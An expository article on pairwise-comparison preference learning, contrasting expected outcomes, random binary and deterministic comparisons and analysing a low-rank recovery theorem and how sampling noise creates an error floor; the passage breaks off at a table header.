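# Noiseless and noisy binary comparisons in preference learning

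## Utilities, choice probabilities and three kinds of comparison data

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers how much people value things from the choices they make. It usually uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks one of two options, such as two films or two chatbot answers. An algorithm uses many of these picks to estimate a number for each option, and the numbers help predict future choices. The statistical methods are about a century old, and people have used them to rank sports teams, wines and academic journals.

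Recommender systems and language models can both be trained on comparisons. A recommender system can ask a viewer which of two films was better, or treat a click on one of four titles as a preference for it over the other three. Developers of language models use comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores answers. In the usual procedure, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit the reward model to these judgements, then train the language model further to give answers with higher scores.

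Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser (2025) point out in *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data* that asking people for comparisons instead of ratings cancels out differences in how generously they rate, avoids rounding their opinions to a whole number of stars, and takes less mental effort. The paper, which appeared at a conference later that year as *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data*, proves that an efficient algorithm can learn personal tastes from a few comparisons per person. However, the proof requires that the algorithm receive, for each question, the probability that the person picks one option over the other, whereas a real person supplies a single pick.

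### One person and two options

A person's *utility* for an option is a number for how much they value it, written x_i for option i. The same person may answer the same question differently on different days, so the standard models turn the difference between two utilities into a probability. The person picks i over j with probability g(x_i − x_j), where g is called the *link function*. It increases from 0 to 1 and treats the two options evenly, so g(−x) = 1 − g(x). If the person values both options equally, they pick each with probability one half.

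The most widely used link is the logistic function, g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after the two statisticians who presented it in 1952. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) describes a behavioural interpretation of the formula, in which a person perceives each utility with a random error and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. Normally distributed errors give a different link and another classical model, the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

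Suppose the person values i at 2 and j at 1, a utility gap of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of picking i over j are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so the probability of picking i is 2.72/3.72, or about 0.731. We can also recover the gap from this probability by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, since ln(0.731/0.269) is about 1.

### Three kinds of data

A learner that puts this question to the person might receive one of three kinds of data. The *expected outcome* is the number 0.73 itself. A *random binary comparison* is 1 (for "i") with probability 0.73 and 0 (for "j") otherwise. A *deterministic comparison* always names the option with the higher utility, so here it is always 1. The table adds a second pair of options, with a gap of 3, because one gap does not show all the differences between the three kinds.

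| What the learner receives | Utility gap of 1 | Utility gap of 3 | If it asks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | 0.73 | 0.95 | the same number |
| Random binary comparison | 1 with probability 0.73, otherwise 0 (variance about 0.20) | 1 with probability 0.95, otherwise 0 (variance about 0.05) | a fresh draw |
| Deterministic comparison | 1 | 1 | the same answer |

Because the link function is known and invertible, a single expected outcome determines the utility gap between two items exactly. For ten films, nine expected outcomes (film 1 against film 2, film 2 against film 3, and so on) would give every difference in the person's utilities without any statistical estimation.

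A random binary comparison is correct on average, but each answer has a large error. In the example, the answer is usually 0.27 above the expected outcome and otherwise 0.73 below it. This difference is the *sampling noise*. It averages to zero over many repetitions, but slowly. After 100 independent answers to this question, the estimate of the utility gap would still have a standard error of about 0.23. Even unlimited answers would reveal only the choice probability. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, accordingly treat the choice probability for each pair covered by the data as the information that comparison data encode.

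Deterministic answers give only the direction of each preference, so the learner cannot directly observe its strength.

Authors use "noiseless" or "noise-free" for two of these kinds of data. Sankagiri and colleagues use "noiseless" for expected outcomes. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, use "noise-free" for deterministic answers. They set the random error in the perceived utilities to zero, which leaves only the choice probabilities 0, 0.5 (for a tie) and 1. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, model a person as a point in a space of features and assume that the person prefers the nearer option. Their noiseless measurement is a real number, the exact difference between the squared distances to the two options. With a known link function, this difference and an expected outcome are interchangeable, so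 their usage is close to that of Sankagiri and colleagues. Readers who take "noiseless comparisons" in a theorem to mean yes-or-no answers without mistakes may therefore think the theorem proves much more than it does.

### Many people and many options

The utilities of n₂ options for n₁ people form the *utility matrix* X, with one row per person and one column per option. Person u picks option i over option j with probability g(x_ui − x_uj), as before, but each person now has their own utilities.

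Without some further assumption, pooling data from different people doesn't help. Each row of the table could be anything, whatever the other rows contain, so a learner would have to study each person separately. In the lecture slides *Learning Human Preferences From Clicks to Conversations*, Sankagiri (2025) puts the number of comparisons needed per person on the order of n₂ log n₂. For a catalogue of 3,000 films, that is tens of thousands of comparisons, more than any viewer will answer.

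The usual remedy is to assume that everyone's taste depends on a few hidden features. Each person u has a short list of r numbers, such as how much they care about comedy and about action, and each film has a matching list of how much comedy and action it contains. The person's utility for the film is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the people's lists are the rows of a matrix U and the films' lists are the rows of a matrix V, the whole table of utilities is X = UV^T. Such a product of two thin matrices has *low rank*. The algorithm has to find the features from the comparisons, so nobody needs to name or measure them.

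When r = 2, a viewer with tastes (1, 0) cares about comedy and is indifferent to action. If film P has features (2, 1) and film Q has features (1, 1), their utilities to this viewer are 2 and 1, and the viewer chooses P with probability 0.73. A second viewer with tastes (0, 1) gives both films a utility of 1 and chooses each with probability 0.5. When the utility table is large, U and V have far fewer entries than the table. In one simulation by Sankagiri and colleagues, with 2,000 people, 3,000 options and rank 3, the table has 6 million entries, while U and V together have 15,000.

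Real tastes will rarely fit a few features exactly, and Negahban and colleagues also give results for matrices that are only close to low rank. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the low-rank assumption to build personal reward models for language models. Each option is a prompt paired with an answer. There are too many possible pairs to store V as a table, so *LoRe* trains a neural network to compute the features of any pair. Each user then needs only a short list of weights, which the system can learn from a few comparisons while the network stays fixed.

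Theorems also require an assumption about how the learner's questions are chosen. In the model of Sankagiri and colleagues, each data point begins with a triplet (u; i, j) of a person u and two different options i and j. The person is drawn uniformly at random from the n₁ people, and the pair is drawn independently and uniformly from all possible pairs. Negahban and colleagues allow some pairs to be more likely than others and some never to occur, since asking a shopper to choose between a car and a phone makes little sense.

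Random questions work only if the information in the table is well spread out. Imagine 2,000 people who are indifferent among 3,000 films, except for one person who adores one film. A random triplet includes both that person and that film about once in 3 million draws, and every other expected outcome is one half. No realistic sample would include the exception. A condition called *incoherence* excludes such tables. Sankagiri and colleagues measure it by stacking the feature lists of all people and all options, suitably scaled, into one matrix with n = n₁ + n₂ rows. They define μ as the largest squared row length divided by the average squared row length. It equals 1 when all rows have the same length and n when only one row is nonzero. The theorem requires more data when μ is larger. Their simulated matrices had μ of about 1.01, close to the ideal. Negahban and colleagues achieve a similar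 effect by capping the largest utility in the table.

### What a learner can and cannot recover

Comparisons of any kind, however many the learner collects, cannot reveal a constant added to all of one person's utilities, because they depend only on the differences between those utilities. Adding 100 to both utilities of the viewer in the example makes them 102 and 101, but the gap is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. The constant can differ from person to person, so comparisons cannot show whether one viewer enjoys films more than another does. Researchers conventionally handle this *shift invariance* by centring the matrix so that each row sums to zero. Sankagiri and colleagues do so by making the features of the options sum to zero. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), which ranks language models on different tasks from sparse comparisons, imposes the zero-sum condition on each task's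 row of scores. Negahban and colleagues note that the ambiguity grows if the questions never compare a car with a phone, because the utilities of cars and phones can then shift separately.

Annotators for reward models compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons cannot determine a constant added to the scores of all answers to that prompt. If a reward model gives an answer to one question a score of 4 and an answer to another question a score of 2, the first answer is not necessarily better.

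The hidden features are also ambiguous. If the axes of the comedy-and-action plane are turned by 45 degrees, the viewer's tastes change from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), film P becomes (2.12, −0.71) and film Q becomes (1.41, 0), but the products still sum to 2 and 1. In general, replacing U and V with UR and VR for any rotation R leaves the utilities unchanged, since (UR)(VR)^T = UV^T. Because of this *rotation invariance*, the data can't show whether the true features are "comedy" and "action" or "comedy plus action" and "action minus comedy". Doubling every number in U and halving every number in V also leaves the utilities unchanged. Sankagiri and colleagues remove that second freedom with a penalty that keeps the two matrices in balance, and they measure the error of an estimate by its distance from the nearest rotated copy of the true matrices. These ambiguities don't matter to someone who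 only wants the utilities, since neither change affects them.

Within these limits "recovery" still has several meanings, and a theorem about one may say little about another.

*Exact recovery* means that the estimate equals the centred utility matrix, or can be made arbitrarily close to it with more computing time and no more data. Canal and colleagues use exact real-valued measurements, so they can reduce exact recovery to whether a system of linear equations has a single solution.

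When the answers are random, the natural aim is *recovery within an error*, which means estimating the utilities approximately. Negahban and colleagues bound the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true utilities, and the bound shrinks as the data grow. A small error in the utilities also means a small error in the predicted choice probabilities, because the slope of the logistic curve is never above 1/4. For example, an error of 0.2 in a utility gap changes the predicted probability by at most 0.05.

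*Correct ranking* requires only the right order. A learner that estimates the gap in the example at 0.1 orders the options correctly but puts the choice probability at 0.52 instead of 0.73. A learner with very accurate utilities can still reverse two options that are nearly tied.

Good prediction can mean predicting which choice is more likely or predicting the probability of each choice. For reward models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking both on held-out comparisons, along with the model's effect in use. It also advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

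Ge and colleagues study utilities that are a weighted sum of known features, with question pairs drawn from a distribution that the learner does not control. If the answers are deterministic and correct, a learner can efficiently predict which option a person prefers in new pairs, but for many such distributions no reasonable number of answers is enough to estimate the weights themselves. Good predictions on pairs from the same distribution are therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the person's underlying values.

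Sankagiri and colleagues prove their guarantee for exact comparison data. Given expected outcomes and a good starting guess, their algorithm converges to the true features at an exponential rate. They left random binary comparisons to future work, and the theorem in Sankagiri's slides of November 2025 is still for noiseless data. Each recorded choice is a 1 or a 0, whereas the theorem uses a probability such as 0.73. How much of the guarantee holds for binary outcomes, and what can a learner still recover where it fails?

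## What has been proved when expected outcomes are observed

Sankagiri and colleagues estimate the hidden features by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Negahban and colleagues had already proved guarantees for a convex version that searches over the whole utility matrix. Convex means roughly that every downhill path ends at the lowest point, but this version is slow on large tables. Practitioners with large datasets therefore fit the two thin feature matrices directly, and before 2025 nobody had proved that this faster search finds the right answer when the data are comparisons.

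The faster search is harder to analyse because it multiplies unknowns together. Sankagiri's slides illustrate this with the function (xy − 1)². Its lowest value, 0, occurs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), among other points, but it equals 1 halfway between them, at (0, 0). The slope at (0, 0) is zero in every direction, so an algorithm that starts there and follows the slope never moves. Near (1, 1), the function looks like a valley with steep sides, and following the slope leads quickly to the bottom. The theorem covers a neighbourhood like the one around (1, 1).

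### The loss function

Any candidate features U and V imply a utility gap z for each triplet (u; i, j), namely the sum of products of person u's list with the difference between the lists of options i and j. If the learner's datum for that triplet is w, the loss is

−w ln g(z) − (1 − w) ln(1 − g(z)),

and the total loss L is the average over all m data. When w is a 1 or a 0, this is the usual negative log-likelihood of a yes-or-no answer. Sankagiri and colleagues keep the formula but set w to the expected outcome g(z*), where z* is the true gap.

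For the viewer who values two films at 2 and 1, z* = 1 and w = 0.731. The loss is 0.693 for a candidate gap of 0, 0.582 for a gap of 1 and 0.665 for a gap of 2. It is lowest at the true gap. It isn't zero there, because the choice is unpredictable, but only the position of the minimum matters for the fit.

For the logistic link, the slope of this loss with respect to z is the *residual*, g(z) − w. (Other links multiply the residual by a positive factor.) With expected outcomes, w = g(z*), so the residual at the true features is 0 for every triplet. The gradient of L at the truth is therefore exactly zero, whichever questions the sample contains and however few they are. This makes the truth a stationary point, so gradient descent started there stays there. For a triplet with g(z*) = 0.73, a random answer would leave a residual of −0.27 or 0.73.

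The penalty, or regulariser, that keeps U and V in balance is a small constant times ‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the penalty compares the sum of squares of the people's numbers with that of the options' numbers. If both sums are 100, the penalty is zero. Doubling U and halving V changes the sums to 400 and 25, and the squared difference rises to 140,625. The true features, scaled evenly, have a penalty of zero, the lowest possible value, so they are still a stationary point with the penalty added.

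### Projected gradient descent

The algorithm stacks U and V into one matrix Z with n = n₁ + n₂ rows and repeats three operations.

1. It moves Z a small distance η (the step size) against the gradient.
2. It shortens every row that is longer than (4/3)√(μ/n) times the size of the starting matrix Z⁰, without changing the row's direction.
3. It subtracts the average option row from every option row, so that the options' features sum to zero.

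The second and third operations are *projections*, meaning that each replaces Z with the nearest matrix that meets a condition. Shortening the long rows keeps the estimate incoherent. Without this step, a few rows could grow until the utility gaps they imply lie on the nearly flat ends of the logistic curve, where the loss has too little curvature for the proof. Centring removes the shift invariance. The loss is flat along such shifts, so the gradient would never correct them.

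The two projections interfere slightly, because centring can lengthen a row that the algorithm has just shortened. Sankagiri and colleagues show that centring at most doubles the length of the longest row, and they allow for this in the proof. The length limit depends on μ, a property of the unknown true features, so in practice a user of the exact algorithm would have to guess μ.

### The theorem

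The statement also uses the ratio κ = σ₁/σ_r, where the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_r of the utility matrix measure the strength of its r hidden patterns. The number τ, between 0 and 1, measures how evenly steep the link function is over the gaps that can arise during the search, with 1 meaning that the steepness does not vary. Finally, Δ(Z) is the difference between an estimate Z and the nearest rotated copy of the true features.

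Theorem 3.1 of the paper assumes that

- the data are expected outcomes for m independent, uniformly random triplets, with m at least 10⁷ (μrκ/τ)² n log(8n/δ);
- the starting guess satisfies ‖Δ(Z⁰)‖² ≤ (τ/50) σ_r, which is the warm start;
- the step size is below a limit proportional to (τ/μrκ)².

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate after t steps satisfies

‖Δ(Zᵗ)‖² ≤ (1 − αη/4)ᵗ ‖Δ(Z⁰)‖² for every t,

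where α is a positive constant that depends on the link, the size of the table and σ_r.

The squared error thus shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step and tends to zero on a fixed dataset, which is exact recovery. The only randomness is in which questions the learner receives, since the triplets determine the answers, and δ is the probability that the set of questions is uninformative.

The required sample grows in proportion to nr² log n. The features contain about nr numbers, so no method could work with a much smaller sample, and the paper describes the dependence on problem size as near-optimal. If the numbers of people and films both double, the required sample slightly more than doubles, so the number of comparisons per person barely changes. If each person were studied separately, doubling the number of films would require about twice as many comparisons from each person.

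### Why the error shrinks at each step

After a gradient step of size η, the squared distance to the nearest copy of the truth is at most

‖Δ‖² − 2η⟨∇f, Δ⟩ + η²‖∇f‖²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the loss plus penalty, and ⟨∇f, Δ⟩ is the sum of products of matching entries. Two inequalities control this expression. The first, a form of *strong convexity*, is that ⟨∇f, Δ⟩ is at least c₁‖Δ‖², so the downhill direction points substantially towards the truth. The second, *smoothness*, is that ‖∇f‖² is at most c₂‖Δ‖², so the steps become small as the estimate gets close. (The paper's versions also carry a term for the imbalance between U and V.) Together they multiply the squared error by at most 1 − 2ηc₁ + η²c₂. If c₁ were 1 and c₂ were 10, a step size of 0.1 would give a factor of 0.9, and after 100 steps the squared error would be about 0.00003 of its initial value. The projections do no harm,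 because the true features already satisfy both conditions and moving to the nearest matrix that satisfies them cannot increase the distance to the truth.

Both inequalities depend on the data being noiseless. The gradient is a sum of terms that each contain a residual g(z) − w. Sankagiri and colleagues replace w with g(z*) and apply the mean value theorem, which turns the residual into g′(y)(z − z*) for some y between z and z*. Each residual is then a positive number times the error in the utility gap, so it has the same sign as that error and is zero when the gap is correct. If w were a random answer, the substitution would leave an extra term that does not depend on the estimate and so would remain even when the estimate is correct.

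The error in an estimated gap has a linear part and a quadratic part. Suppose there is one feature, the person's true number is 1 and the true difference between the films is 1, while the estimates are 1 + a and 1 + b. The estimated gap is off by a + b + ab. With a = b = 0.1, the linear part a + b is 0.2 and the quadratic part ab is 0.01. With a = b = 2, each part is 4. The proof shows that ⟨∇L, Δ⟩ is at least a multiple of the average squared linear part, minus a multiple of the average squared quadratic part. The warm start ensures that the linear part dominates.

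If the people's features grow slightly while the options' features shrink to match, a and b cancel and the utilities stay the same to first order. The linear part therefore provides no curvature in this direction. The proof needs the balancing penalty to provide it, as well as to select a balanced solution.

The proof must still show that every possible error shows up in a sparse sample. Averaged over all triplets, the squared error in the gaps equals a known constant, γ = 2/(n₁(n₂ − 1)), times the sum of squared errors in the centred utility matrix. But a sample covers only a small fraction of the triplets, and an unlucky one might miss exactly the gaps that some estimate gets wrong. The proof has to rule this out simultaneously for all estimates near the truth, including those the algorithm computes from the same sample.

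Matrix completion has standard tools for this step, but they require each observation to involve one person and one option. Emmanuel Candès and Benjamin Recht used the fact that keeping the observed entries of a table and setting the others to zero is a projection, since doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Raghunandan Keshavan and colleagues treated each observed entry as a line joining a person to an option in a random graph. Neither description fits comparisons, because a comparison joins one person to two options, and two comparisons by the same person can share an option.

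Sankagiri and colleagues use the *matrix Bernstein inequality* instead. It concerns the average of m independent random matrices and bounds the probability that this average differs from its expected value by more than t in any direction:

P(difference ≥ t) ≤ (d₁ + d₂) exp(−(mt²/2)/(b + 2Lt/3)).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the matrices, L limits the size of each matrix, and b limits their second moment, a measure of spread. The proof applies the inequality by writing all nr errors in the features as one long vector v. For each triplet k, the linear part of the gap error is the product of v with a vector a_k that depends only on the question and the true features. The average squared linear part is then vᵀSv, where S is the average of the matrices a_k a_kᵀ. Only v depends on the estimate. If S is close to its expected value in every direction, every possible v can be detected from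 the sample, so one application of the inequality is enough.

The theorem's conditions come from this calculation. Incoherence limits the length of each a_k, so no single question can dominate the average. The dimension in front of the exponential leads to the logarithm in the sample size. Controlling the linear part requires at least 96μr(κ/ε)² n log(n/δ) data points, where ε is the tolerated relative error. The quadratic part requires more, 845(μrκ/ε)² n log(n/δ), and accounts for the factor r². If ε = τ/50, as in the warm start, 845/ε² is about 2 million/τ², which explains much of the constant 10⁷.

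### Inverting the link

A learner that observes expected outcomes can invert the link function instead of using a likelihood. For the logistic function, this means replacing each expected outcome w with ln(w/(1 − w)). Each observation then becomes an exact linear equation in two entries of the utility matrix, and the learner could fit the features by least squares.

Ranking algorithms have used this idea before, in a simpler setting where everyone shares one order. *Ranking Recovery from Limited Comparisons using Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2018) converts the share y of comparisons that one option wins against another into the ratio 1/y − 1. In the example, the less-liked film wins a share of 0.269, so the ratio is 2.72, or e raised to the utility gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a table of these ratios for all pairs has rank one, so matrix completion can fill in the pairs that nobody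 compared. The ratios are noisy when each share comes from a limited number of comparisons. For that case, the paper's algorithm truncates the shares, since a share of 0 would give an infinite ratio, and replaces the least-squares fit with maximum likelihood. Both methods have the true utilities as a solution when the probabilities are exact, but their estimates differ when the probabilities are noisy.

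Inversion also shows that the theorem depends little on the psychology of choice. Expected outcomes from a Bradley–Terry model and from a Thurstone–Mosteller model carry the same information about the utilities, as long as the learner knows which model applies. The factor 1/τ² in the sample size therefore comes from using the likelihood and not from missing information, since a least-squares fit to the inverted data involves no link function. In practice, inversion would need very precise probabilities when the gaps are large. For example, gaps of 10 and 11 give choice probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.99998, which both round to 1.0000 at four decimal places.

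When expected outcomes are observed, there is no random error to separate from the signal. Two questions remain. One is whether a sparse random set of exact equations, together with low rank, leaves only one solution, and the other is whether a fast algorithm finds that solution even though the search is nonconvex. Sankagiri and colleagues answer both for a neighbourhood of the true solution. Their result is mainly about optimisation, and it does not establish how accurately a given number of real choices would determine a person's tastes.

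### Simulations and the size of the constants

The experiments used two artificial utility matrices of rank 3, one with 200 people and 300 options and the other with 2,000 people and 3,000 options. Both had κ = 1.1 and μ of about 1.01. Triplets were drawn at random, the algorithm was given the exact choice probabilities, and its distance from the true features was recorded after each step. With enough data, the error fell exponentially, as the theorem predicts. With too little data, the error stopped falling before it reached zero. The choice probabilities were exact in those runs too, so the cause was too few equations, not noise.

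The theorem's minimum sample is far larger than the samples that worked. Those sample sizes came from nearly the same formula, but with 10⁷ replaced by 1/4 for the small matrix and 1/2 for the large one, and with τ left out. The table compares the resulting numbers for a failure probability δ of 0.05.

| | 200 people, 300 options | 2,000 people, 3,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem's minimum sample if τ = 1 | about 6 × 10¹¹ | about 8 × 10¹² |
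| Sample in the simulation | about 13,000 | about 320,000 |
| Sample per person | about 64 | about 160 |
| Distinct triplets (counting i, j and j, i once) | about 9 million | about 9 billion |
| Answers that determine every gap without assuming low rank | 59,800 | about 6 million |

For the smaller matrix, the theorem's minimum number of questions is about 70,000 times the number of different questions. Repeating a question adds no information when the answer is an exact probability, so the condition cannot describe how many questions a learner needs. A learner that can choose its questions could determine the whole table with 59,800, by asking each person about a chain of 299 pairs. With the same μ, r, κ and proportions, the theorem's minimum would fall below the number this method would need only when people and options together numbered about 13 billion.

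Even these figures understate the minimum sample, because τ is never 1 for a logistic link when utilities differ. The proof evaluates the link's slope over a range 12 times as wide as its bound on the true utility gaps. If those gaps are at most 1, the range extends to 12, where the logistic curve is almost flat, so τ is about 0.000025. Dividing by τ² multiplies the minimum sample by a further 1.7 billion.

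The guaranteed speed is similarly pessimistic. At that speed, with τ = 1 and the largest permitted step, the squared error in these simulations would take about 12 million steps to halve, so an exponential decline is not necessarily a fast one.

Sankagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are large, but cite the simulations as evidence that moderate ones suffice. This is plausible, since the smaller simulation's 13,000 exact answers are about nine times the roughly 1,500 numbers needed to specify a centred rank-3 matrix of that size. In his slides, Sankagiri shows a run for the larger matrix with only 50 comparisons per person, or 100,000 in total. The theorem is useful for showing how the required sample grows with the number of people, options and features. The simulations are a better guide to a practical sample size, but they use artificial tables that fit the model exactly.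 Sankagiri also notes in his slides that there is no dataset of users' own comparisons on which to test the method.

### The starting guess

Noiseless data and the warm start are the paper's two "major simplifying assumptions". The warm start is also demanding, because the theorem requires the squared error of the starting guess to be at most τ/(100r) of the squared size of the true features. For rank 3 and τ = 1, the starting guess for all the feature lists taken together must be within about 6 per cent of the truth. With τ = 0.000025, the limit is about 0.03 per cent.

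In the simulations, the algorithm converged from much worse starting guesses than the theorem allows. Each guess was the true features plus normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 in each number. For the smaller matrix, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a total squared error of about 375, whereas the theorem's limit would be below 0.7 if the entries of the random matrix used to build the utilities had variance 1. The algorithm also converged without the projections, so the paper suggests that neither the projections nor a close starting guess is necessary in practice. However, each guess was built from the true features, which a real learner would not have.

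According to the abstract of the conference version, the method does better than the theory predicts "even when some assumptions are relaxed". In the paper's first version, the relaxed assumptions are the warm start and the projections. Every simulated answer in that version is an expected outcome, so the experiments provide no evidence about yes-or-no answers.

In ordinary matrix completion, the learner can compute a warm start from the observed entries. It writes them into a table, puts zeros elsewhere and scales up the result to compensate for the missing entries. On average over random samples, this table equals the true matrix. A singular value decomposition then extracts the table's r strongest patterns, which are usually close to those of the true matrix. Keshavan and colleagues proved that this *spectral initialisation* is close enough to the true matrix for a local search to recover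 it.

Sankagiri and colleagues state that the method does not work for comparisons. Its first step fails because a comparison never reveals an entry of the utility matrix. Even if the learner knows that a viewer's utilities for two films differ by 1, it can't fill in either entry, and a choice probability that hasn't been inverted isn't even a linear function of the two entries.

Inverting the link suggests a possible substitute. For each triplet, the learner could add the exact gap to person u's entry for option i and subtract it from the entry for option j. The paper's formulas for random triplets imply that these contributions average γ times the centred utility matrix, so dividing by γ gives a table that is correct on average. Its strongest r patterns might then serve as a starting guess. The theorem assumes that a good guess is available, so it leaves open how many comparisons this method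 would need to get within the theorem's narrow limit.

Proving that the algorithm converges from a random start would also remove the assumption. Rong Ge, Jason Lee and Tengyu Ma did this for matrix completion in 2016 by showing that, with a suitable loss, every local minimum is also a global one. Sankagiri and colleagues leave the corresponding question for comparisons open, even when the learner observes every choice probability exactly.

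## What random binary answers change in the same algorithm

In a real dataset, each w is a recorded choice, 1 or 0. Write it as

w_k = g(z_k*) + ε_k,

where z_k* is the true utility gap in the k-th question and ε_k is the sampling noise. If the choice probability is p, then ε_k equals 1 − p with probability p and −p otherwise. Its mean is zero and its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when the person is indifferent.

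The algorithm of Sankagiri and colleagues runs unchanged on random binary answers, because its loss is already the likelihood of yes-or-no answers. Only the convergence proof depends on expected outcomes. The derivation below is a sketch of how that proof changes, not a published theorem about comparisons.

### The noise term in the gradient

For the logistic link, the loss for one answer simplifies to ln(1 + e^z) − wz, where z is the gap that the candidate features imply. This is linear in w, so replacing the expected outcome with a random answer subtracts ε_k z_k and changes nothing else. The gradient for the whole dataset is therefore

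∇L(Z) = (noiseless gradient at Z) − (1/m) Σ ε_k (A_k + A_kᵀ) Z.

As before, m is the number of answers and Z holds the features of all n = n₁ + n₂ people and options, one per row. The *sampling matrix* A_k records which question produced answer k. It is an n × n matrix of zeros except in person u's row, which has a 1 in option i's column and a −1 in option j's column. Its transpose A_kᵀ is added because the gap depends on the options' features as well as the person's. The product (A_k + A_kᵀ)Z has only three nonzero rows. The person's row contains option i's features minus option j's, the row for i contains the person's features, and the row for j contains the negative of the person's features.

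The viewer with tastes (1, 0) chooses film P, with features (2, 1), over film Q, with features (1, 1), 73 per cent of the time. If the viewer picks P, ε is 0.27. The noise moves the viewer's tastes and the features of P by 0.27 × (1, 0), and the features of Q by the same amount in the opposite direction, all multiplied by η/m. If the viewer picks Q, ε is −0.73, and all three movements are larger and reversed. Weighted by their probabilities, the movements in the two cases sum to zero, but the dataset contains only one of the two cases.

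At the true features Z*, the noiseless gradient is zero and the noise term remains. The truth is therefore no longer a stationary point, and gradient descent that starts there moves away. To find out how far, we need the size of the noise term. The ε_k are independent with mean zero, so its expected squared size is 1/m times the average of p(1 − p)‖(A + Aᵀ)Z*‖² over random questions. The formulas of Sankagiri and colleagues for random triplets imply that this is at most

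γns/(4m),

where γ = 2/(n₁(n₂ − 1)) as before and s is the sum of the singular values of the utility matrix. Four times as much data halves the typical length of the noise term, but no finite dataset makes it vanish.

### The error floor

Let N be the noise term. In the noiseless proof, ⟨∇f, Δ⟩ was at least c₁‖Δ‖², and ‖∇f‖² was at most c₂‖Δ‖². With noise, the first bound loses up to ‖N‖‖Δ‖, because N may point away from the truth. Putting the weaker bounds into the same expression for one gradient step gives, for step sizes η up to c₁/(4c₂),

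new squared error ≤ (1 − ηc₁/2) × old squared error + (η/c₁ + 2η²)‖N‖².

The first term still shrinks the error by a fixed factor, and the second adds a little back at every step. If the factor is 0.9 and the added amount is 0.001, the bound falls from 1 to about 0.01 and stays there. This level, the *error floor*, is about 2‖N‖²/c₁² for small steps. Running the algorithm for longer does not lower it, because every step uses the same answers, with the same errors.

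The floor depends on the size of the problem in a simple way. The constant c₁ is proportional to ξγσ_r, where ξ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the gaps that can arise and σ_r is the smallest nonzero singular value of the utility matrix. Dividing the bound on ‖N‖² by c₁² gives the squared error in the features. Multiplying by the largest singular value σ₁ converts this, up to a constant, into squared error in the utilities, and dividing by n₁n₂ gives the average per entry. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

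mean squared error per entry ≈ C (κ/ξ)² r(n₁ + n₂)/m,

where C is a constant and κ = σ₁/σ_r. A guarantee that holds with high probability would add a logarithmic factor. Since r(n₁ + n₂) is roughly the number of unknown features, the squared error is roughly proportional to the number of unknowns per answer.

More expected outcomes don't help once there are enough equations to determine the table. With random answers, doubling the data halves the squared error however much has already been collected.

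The error also falls exponentially to a floor in some other low-rank problems. Chen and Wainwright (2015), in *Fast low-rank estimation by projected gradient descent*, gave general conditions under which this kind of algorithm converges exponentially up to a statistical tolerance. They verified the conditions for several models, including one-bit matrix completion, but not for pairwise comparisons.

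### How noise changes the curvature

If the algorithm searched over the utilities themselves, noise would change the gradient of the loss but not its curvature, because the second derivative of ln(1 + e^z) − wz with respect to z does not depend on w. In the factorised problem, noise also affects the curvature.

In the earlier one-feature case, the person's number and the difference between the films are both 1. Raising the first to 1 + a and lowering the second to 1 − a changes the gap by only −a², so the loss changes by about εa². With the expected outcome, ε is 0 and the loss is flat in this direction, as before. If the person picks the preferred film, ε is 0.27 and the loss curves upwards. If the person picks the other film, ε is −0.73 and the loss falls whether a is positive or negative, so the true features are at a local maximum of the loss in this direction.

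Over many answers, most of these contributions cancel, leaving a noise term −WZ in the gradient, where W = (1/m) Σ ε_k (A_k + A_kᵀ). Since Z is the sum of the true features Z* and the error Δ, this term has two parts. The part −WZ* is constant and creates the floor. The part −WΔ grows in proportion to the error, so it acts as a change in curvature. It can reduce the curvature by at most ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W. The local argument therefore holds only if ‖W‖ is smaller than the curvature of the noiseless loss, about ξγσ_r.

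The matrix Bernstein inequality from the noiseless proof also controls W. For a failure probability δ and a large enough sample, it bounds ‖W‖ by about

√(ln(n/δ) / (m × min(n₁, n₂ − 1))).

If the typical size of the utilities stays the same as the table grows, and the numbers of people and options grow in proportion, this is small enough once m is of order rn log n. The noiseless theorem already requires a sample of order r²n log n, so preserving the curvature does not make the required sample grow any faster.

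The floor must also lie inside the warm-start region, because the curvature bound holds only within a certain distance of the truth. If the floor is beyond that distance, the recursion allows the error to grow until the estimate leaves the region, and the proof does not cover the next step. In the theorem of Sankagiri and colleagues, the region is ‖Δ‖² ≤ τσ_r/50. With noisy data, this requirement restricts the sample size as well as the starting guess, because even a perfect starting guess would not keep the estimate in a region smaller than the floor.

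### A worked example

In Sankagiri and colleagues' smaller simulation, with 200 people and 300 options, about 13,000 expected outcomes were enough to recover a table with 3 × (200 + 299 − 3) = 1,488 free parameters.

Classical statistics gives an approximate lower bound on the error from the same number of random answers. Each answer carries at most 1/4 unit of information about its utility gap, since the information is p(1 − p). A learner estimating only one gap from m answers would therefore have a squared error of at least about 4/m. When maximum likelihood fits d parameters together, the average squared error over random questions is at least about 4d/m. With d = 1,488 and m = 13,000, this bound is about 0.46 per utility difference, whereas exact data would give zero error.

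| Random answers | Answers per person | Squared error per utility difference | Typical error |
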